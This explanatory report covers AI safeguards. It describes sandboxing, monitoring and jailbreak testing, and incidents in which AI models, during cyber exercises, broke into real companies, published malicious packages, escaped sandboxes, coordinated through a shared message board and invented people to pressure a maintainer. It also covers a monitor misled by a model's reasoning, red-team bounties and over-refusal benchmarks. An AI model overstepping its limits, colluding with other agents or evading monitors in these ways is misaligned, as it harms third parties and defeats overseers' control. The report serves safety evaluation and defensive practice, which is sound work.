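OpenAI estimates users' ages, partly from how they use their accounts, to decide who gets the adult version. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system identifies 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers. It will restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users will be adults, who then have to prove their age. The other ten teenagers will get the adult version. Character.AI, a service built around role-play, went further in November 2025 and stopped offering open-ended chat to anyone under 18.

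### Limiting what a chatbot can reach

A chatbot that can run commands may do harm directly, so developers also have to limit what its commands can affect.

A chatbot can ask the user for approval before each risky step, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that people paid less attention to these requests the more they saw. Users approved about 93% of them, though that alone is little evidence of inattention, since most of the steps were presumably harmless. Anthropic now puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what the model can do.

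The usual starting point is a sandbox, often a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software with its own files and operating system. If the model deletes everything, the user loses only the contents of the sandbox. A sandbox offers little protection if it can send commands to other machines, so the operator should block outgoing connections or allow them only to the few addresses the task requires.

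Passwords and access keys need the same treatment. A model that prepares a sales report needs a key that can read the sales table but can't change it or open the payroll. Better still, the harness can keep the key outside the sandbox and make the request itself, so the model has no key to leak.

Finally, a separate system can monitor the model's actions in real time and stop the run if the model accesses something it shouldn't. Reviewing the records afterwards takes fewer resources, but may be too late to prevent harm.

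### Real companies in a pretend exercise

Cybersecurity testers often use a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve secret text, called the flag. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped such a test and got into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations.

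Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, so a small sample would probably have missed them all.

The testing company Irregular had supplied the exercises. Anthropic's prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction clarifying that the models had not escaped. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models because the exercises were meant to measure what they could do.

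Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real one. After failing to find the flag on the intended machine, the model searched more widely, found the real company's website and broke in. It identified the site as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It downloaded users' records and, in one run, deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 made a much more elaborate attempt. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software, to get its fictional target to install it. Creating an account took hundreds of steps, including failed attempts to find money for a phone number. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines'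 clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to access the company's database.

The third model was an internal one that Anthropic had built for research. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether it was on the real internet and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it later realised that the company was real.

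In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It then looked elsewhere and took control of a stranger's machine. Over the rest of the run, it tried seven more times to give up. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

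The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the first known incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The letter added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested Anthropic would ever have caught it with its own systems. This criticism looks stronger after the fourth incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic has since hired METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

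### Two explanations from Anthropic

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. It argued that the models had been misinformed and had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and identified two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue (biased reasoning), and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task (recklessness).

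In one of several experiments, researchers took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its commands and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, after about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also rewound the run to just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with actions outside the sandbox about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

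The last result suggests that the July explanation was partly right. A model that disregarded whether its victims were real would have carried on even when they clearly were, but this one mostly stopped. When it was unclear whether they were real, the model showed no caution and did very little to find out.

Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It seems to have respected limits when it encountered them but almost never checked whether there were any. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, since the model had already identified it as real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

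The internal model's good behaviour in the original run initially reassured Anthropic, but it was probably luck. When researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause, but it suspects two factors. Much of a model's training takes place in simulated settings, so when it is unclear whether a setting is real, the model may lean towards treating it as simulated. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on extra tasks, some of them impossible, that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It instead released a version trained without those tasks because employees found that one more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake.

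### How often it happens when repeated

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. To compare models, it counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malware or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
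| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The table is therefore stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models are steadily improving. In a related test of whether models would try to break out of a sandbox, the two newer models did better than all the older ones. Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.6.

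These figures don't estimate how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke it and nobody knows how often users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The newer models also acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake, and attacking a simulated company hurts nobody. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its environment was fake when it was on the real internet.

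### Models that got out, and models that were let out

Unlike the models in Anthropic's incident, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes had no internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software that was connected to the internet. The models found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to get out. Models working on separate tasks also used the service as a message board to share discoveries. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test.

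Pretence had little to do with this. One model wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but continued after another model posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some other models declined to take part.

In a separate case at AISI, testers had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools, which meant the models didn't have to break out of the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of the actions taken by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

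Almost all of these cases began when a model got stuck. Opus 4.7 couldn't find its flag, and two other Claude models had lost their targets. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in their test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

### Running an exercise safely

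Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company now expects anyone testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to write prompts. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed, and should phrase the limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the machine turns out to be online, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to explain away whatever it finds there.

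Instructions also become less effective as a conversation continues. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its limits just before a harmful step, it stopped 90% of the time, but when the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped 40% of the time. The operator therefore needs barriers that work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

Testers need to check those barriers before every exercise, since Anthropic and Irregular had both believed theirs was sealed. Anthropic recommends having the model look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution and give the model a way to stop. When researchers gave the internal model a command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

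A live monitor should be given the limits of the exercise and should judge the model mainly by its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did during its incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The cyber classifiers on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents initially reported, but the opening instructions of an ordinary exercise also trigger them, so testers can't simply leave them on.

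In its constitution, Anthropic already tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what its actions would do if it were real. Mythos 5 considered early on what publishing its package would do on the real internet, but then decided on poor evidence that the internet was simulated. This is a good reason to train models more on this guidance, but an even stronger reason not to rely on them following it. AISI likewise concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test the limits. It now requires a specific justification before giving a test internet access, even though tests without access are less realistic.

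The same precautions apply outside cybersecurity. Suppose a shop asks a chatbot to test its refund system and tells it that all the customers are invented. If someone has entered the address of the live system by mistake, the chatbot will have no particular reason to suspect this and will refund real people. If the chatbot's access key works only on the test copy, it will get an error message instead.

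## Checking that the safeguards hold

Anthropic and Irregular believed that their cybersecurity exercises had no internet access, and neither noticed the mistake until after Claude models had broken into real companies. A developer can be just as wrong about a classifier or a model's refusal training. The best way to find out whether these safeguards work is to have people attack them before release and keep checking them afterwards.

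### A procedure in five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent. If a developer's usage rules forbid cyberattacks, for example, its safeguards must stop users from getting help with them. AISI suggests that developers also state which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they are making. A developer might claim that someone with a biology degree and 100 hours to spend can't get its chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous virus. Testers can try to disprove a claim that specific more easily than a general claim that the model is safe.

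The claim should also state how long the protection has to last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen fast, so someone will eventually offer the same ability without safeguards. AISI thinks strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay cheap, widespread misuse while governments and companies prepare.

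Next, the developer lists its safeguards. AISI distinguishes those that stop a user from getting harmful help, those that keep attackers from using the system at all, and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards work, with outsiders either collecting or checking it. After that, it plans when to repeat the tests. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, writes down its reasons and shows them to outsiders for criticism.

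AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* followed in May 2025 with an example of such a written argument, called a safety case. In the example, a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards, then uses that figure to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would deter.

Developers need to retest after every change, because fixing one problem can cause another. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August so that the classifier would let more requests through, some of which could have been harmful. Safeguards can also get weaker without changing, as attackers invent new jailbreaks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and also ran new automated attacks.

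### Testers and their access

Developers often pay outsiders for each jailbreak they report, an arrangement called a bug bounty. A bounty attracts many people with different ideas, while a contracted specialist may know far more about the subject. Software can also try thousands of jailbreaks.

Testers should get at least as much access as a real attacker, and preferably more, since a safeguard that withstands a well-informed tester will probably withstand a less informed attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes an automated test in which an unrestricted model tries to get help with a cyberattack in a sandbox. It can make up to 400 calls to the protected model and is told after each one whether a safeguard blocked the call. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

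The layers also need separate tests. Without its classifiers, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. It did better with the safety instructions it gets on Anthropic's own website. Someone who attacked only the finished product could easily have missed this weakness because the classifiers would have hidden it, but it would matter a great deal to an attacker who got past them.

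### Measuring the help an attacker gets

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the chatbot answers. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

To count useful answers, testers have to decide what makes an answer useful. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a list of criteria for each of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak counts as serious if it gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

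These thresholds make results comparable, but they can leave out partial successes. A jailbreak that got complete answers to five questions wouldn't count as serious. An answer that met only seven criteria might still help an attacker who already knew the rest.

Testers can also measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests. This gives a rough idea of which attackers the safeguard will stop. A safeguard that an expert can break in ten minutes will deter almost nobody, but if breaking it takes several weeks, it may deter everyone except a well-funded group.

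### Why counting refusals isn't enough

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, a large improvement on its predecessor. But the refusal rate doesn't show what was in the other 8.5% of answers. If they were vague or wrong, the model was safer than the rate suggests. A model trained to give safe partial answers will also score worse than one that refuses everything, even if neither helps an attacker.

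A refusal count can also make a chatbot look better than it is. A chatbot that refused every request would score 100% but be useless. A high score may also mean that the test requests were easy to recognise, and an attacker needs only one reliable jailbreak, even if many others fail.

Testers therefore need to try harmless requests too. XSTest, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program), and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. With its original instructions, Llama 2 refused nearly all the unsafe questions but also 38% of the safe ones.

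Recent models seem much better at handling unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says that the model behind Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. That result doesn't include Fable 5.1's classifiers, which blocked more defensive programming work than Claude Opus 5's classifiers but much less than Fable 5's.

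A safeguard can block very little ordinary traffic overall and still block many requests from a small group of users. In its December 2025 trial, Anthropic's probe-based classifier system flagged about 500 of every million real requests. If biologists sent 1,000 of every million requests and all the flags fell on them, half their requests would be blocked, even though the overall rate would be only 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in that system, whose first-stage probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with. A tester should therefore report the rate on ordinary traffic and, separately, the rate on borderline questions from the people most likely to ask them.

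### 1,736 hours of attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in this way. The first is a newer implementation of the 2025 design, which checks requests and answers separately.

| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 0.073% |
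| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, but none that answered all eight questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four jailbreaks had done so against the separate checks, taking an average of 27 hours each.

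The final system has the lowest rate, but one jailbreak is very little evidence. If it were no better than the separate checks, testers would expect to find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that it beats the two versions in between is weaker still. The final system also refused more real requests than either of them, so some of its advantage may come from being stricter. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series. The low refusal rate and low running cost are better established than the gain in security.

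### Tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Before releasing Fable 5 in June, Anthropic ran a bounty on its cyber safeguards, and testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. SC World reports that they made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, fairly simple dual-use tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window". AISI's testers specialise in this work, so I give their partial success more weight than many hours of failure by less experienced people.

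Fable 5.1 went through similar tests before its release. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and decided that none of the 11 broke its rules. In one, the model found and repaired a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, testers obtained separate pieces of help that the rules also allow. Six of the ten cases produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model.

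Anthropic's ruling follows the company's own rules, but attackers can also use two models, so it matters whether Fable 5.1's share of the work gave them anything new. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well alone. Testers could check this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable's help.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The time this took had risen sharply in some cases. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older one's protections against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the newer one's. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while for the 7-hour one the expert had to develop a new attack.

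This is encouraging, but it compares only two systems on one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies gives times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that quotes only its biology result may therefore make its safeguards as a whole look much better than they are.

More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work developers put into defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language that the system monitoring it doesn't.

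### What 1,000 hours without a jailbreak show

By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is consistent with a true rate of about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. At that rate, an attacker who spent 100 hours would have a 26% chance of finding one (1 − e<sup>−0.3</sup>). A hundred such attackers would find about 30 between them on average. For the 1,736 hours spent on the final Constitutional Classifiers system, the upper limit is about 1.7 per 1,000 hours.

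These figures assume that later attackers will resemble the testers and that every hour of work is equally productive, and neither assumption is safe. In the bounty on the two-stage system, testers made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so attackers may also come to need fewer hours of human work.

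How the hours are divided matters too. If every jailbreak takes at least 30 hours of continuous work, 1,000 people who each try for an hour will find nothing, while one patient person may succeed within a week. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers can use it without searching for their own.

Real attacks are in some ways harder than bounty testing. A bounty tester can usually keep trying after hundreds of blocked requests, whereas an attacker may lose his account. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Testers should therefore also measure how quickly the monitoring system detects an attack, since a jailbreak that takes 300 hours to find is much less useful if the developer closes the account after three hours.

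### Reports, appeals and responses after release

Developers still learn about weaknesses from outside researchers after release. To decide which reports are urgent, Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The level depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. Reviewers can raise the level if it seems too low but can't lower it.

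The scale depends on what other tools can do at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone knew about it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably also score 0 or close to it. This is a sensible way to judge uplift, but a developer can make a jailbreak look minor by comparing the model with unusually capable tools.

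Appeals against blocks and account closures provide evidence about false positives. Suppose a developer closes 1,000 accounts, 100 of the owners appeal and 40 win. Then at least 4% of the closures were mistakes. The true share could be much higher, since many innocent people won't bother to appeal. But it's probably below 40%, because innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones. Appeals provide even less evidence about mistaken fallbacks to a weaker model, because a user who still gets a decent answer has little reason to complain.

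Threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have caught, provide evidence about attacks that got past safeguards. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The details in such reports help other companies recognise similar attacks. The reports can't be used to measure how common misuse is, because developers can report only what they detect, and a longer report next year could mean either more misuse or better monitoring.

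When a developer confirms a serious jailbreak, it can block the technique, close the accounts involved, limit the model to vetted users or withdraw the model. Anthropic now promises to start work on countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases and is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. It has also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to let the government test the new safeguards independently.

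Withdrawing a model is the surest of these measures and the most disruptive. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to an older one. A developer should decide in advance what would justify a withdrawal, who can order it and what its customers will use instead. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but objected that the June order didn't come from a transparent process based on technical facts.

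### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot harmless questions and count how many it refuses or passes to a weaker model, provided the chatbot tells users when this happens. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this for Fable 5's original limit on AI research, because the model didn't tell users when the limit applied. Outsiders can also compare what developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that document with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they are.

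It is much harder for outsiders to check how well a safeguard stops harmful requests. They would need the test questions, the answers and the records of failed attempts, and publishing these could help attackers. Outsiders also don't know how much harmful help a chatbot has given to real users, and its developer knows only about the cases it has found.

A dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard it is to check that safeguards hold. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model and shared examples. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined them and found that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content out of it. Anthropic may well be right, but readers can't check the usage records.

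Government institutes can check some of this on the public's behalf. AISI's progress against Fable 5 is useful evidence because Anthropic had no reason to want that result. But the public learned of it from Anthropic, in one sentence that didn't say how long the test lasted or how far AISI got. Developers could let an institute like AISI publish such details itself and rule on disputed cases, such as the 11 that Trajectory Labs reported. The institute could do both without revealing how anyone got past the safeguards.
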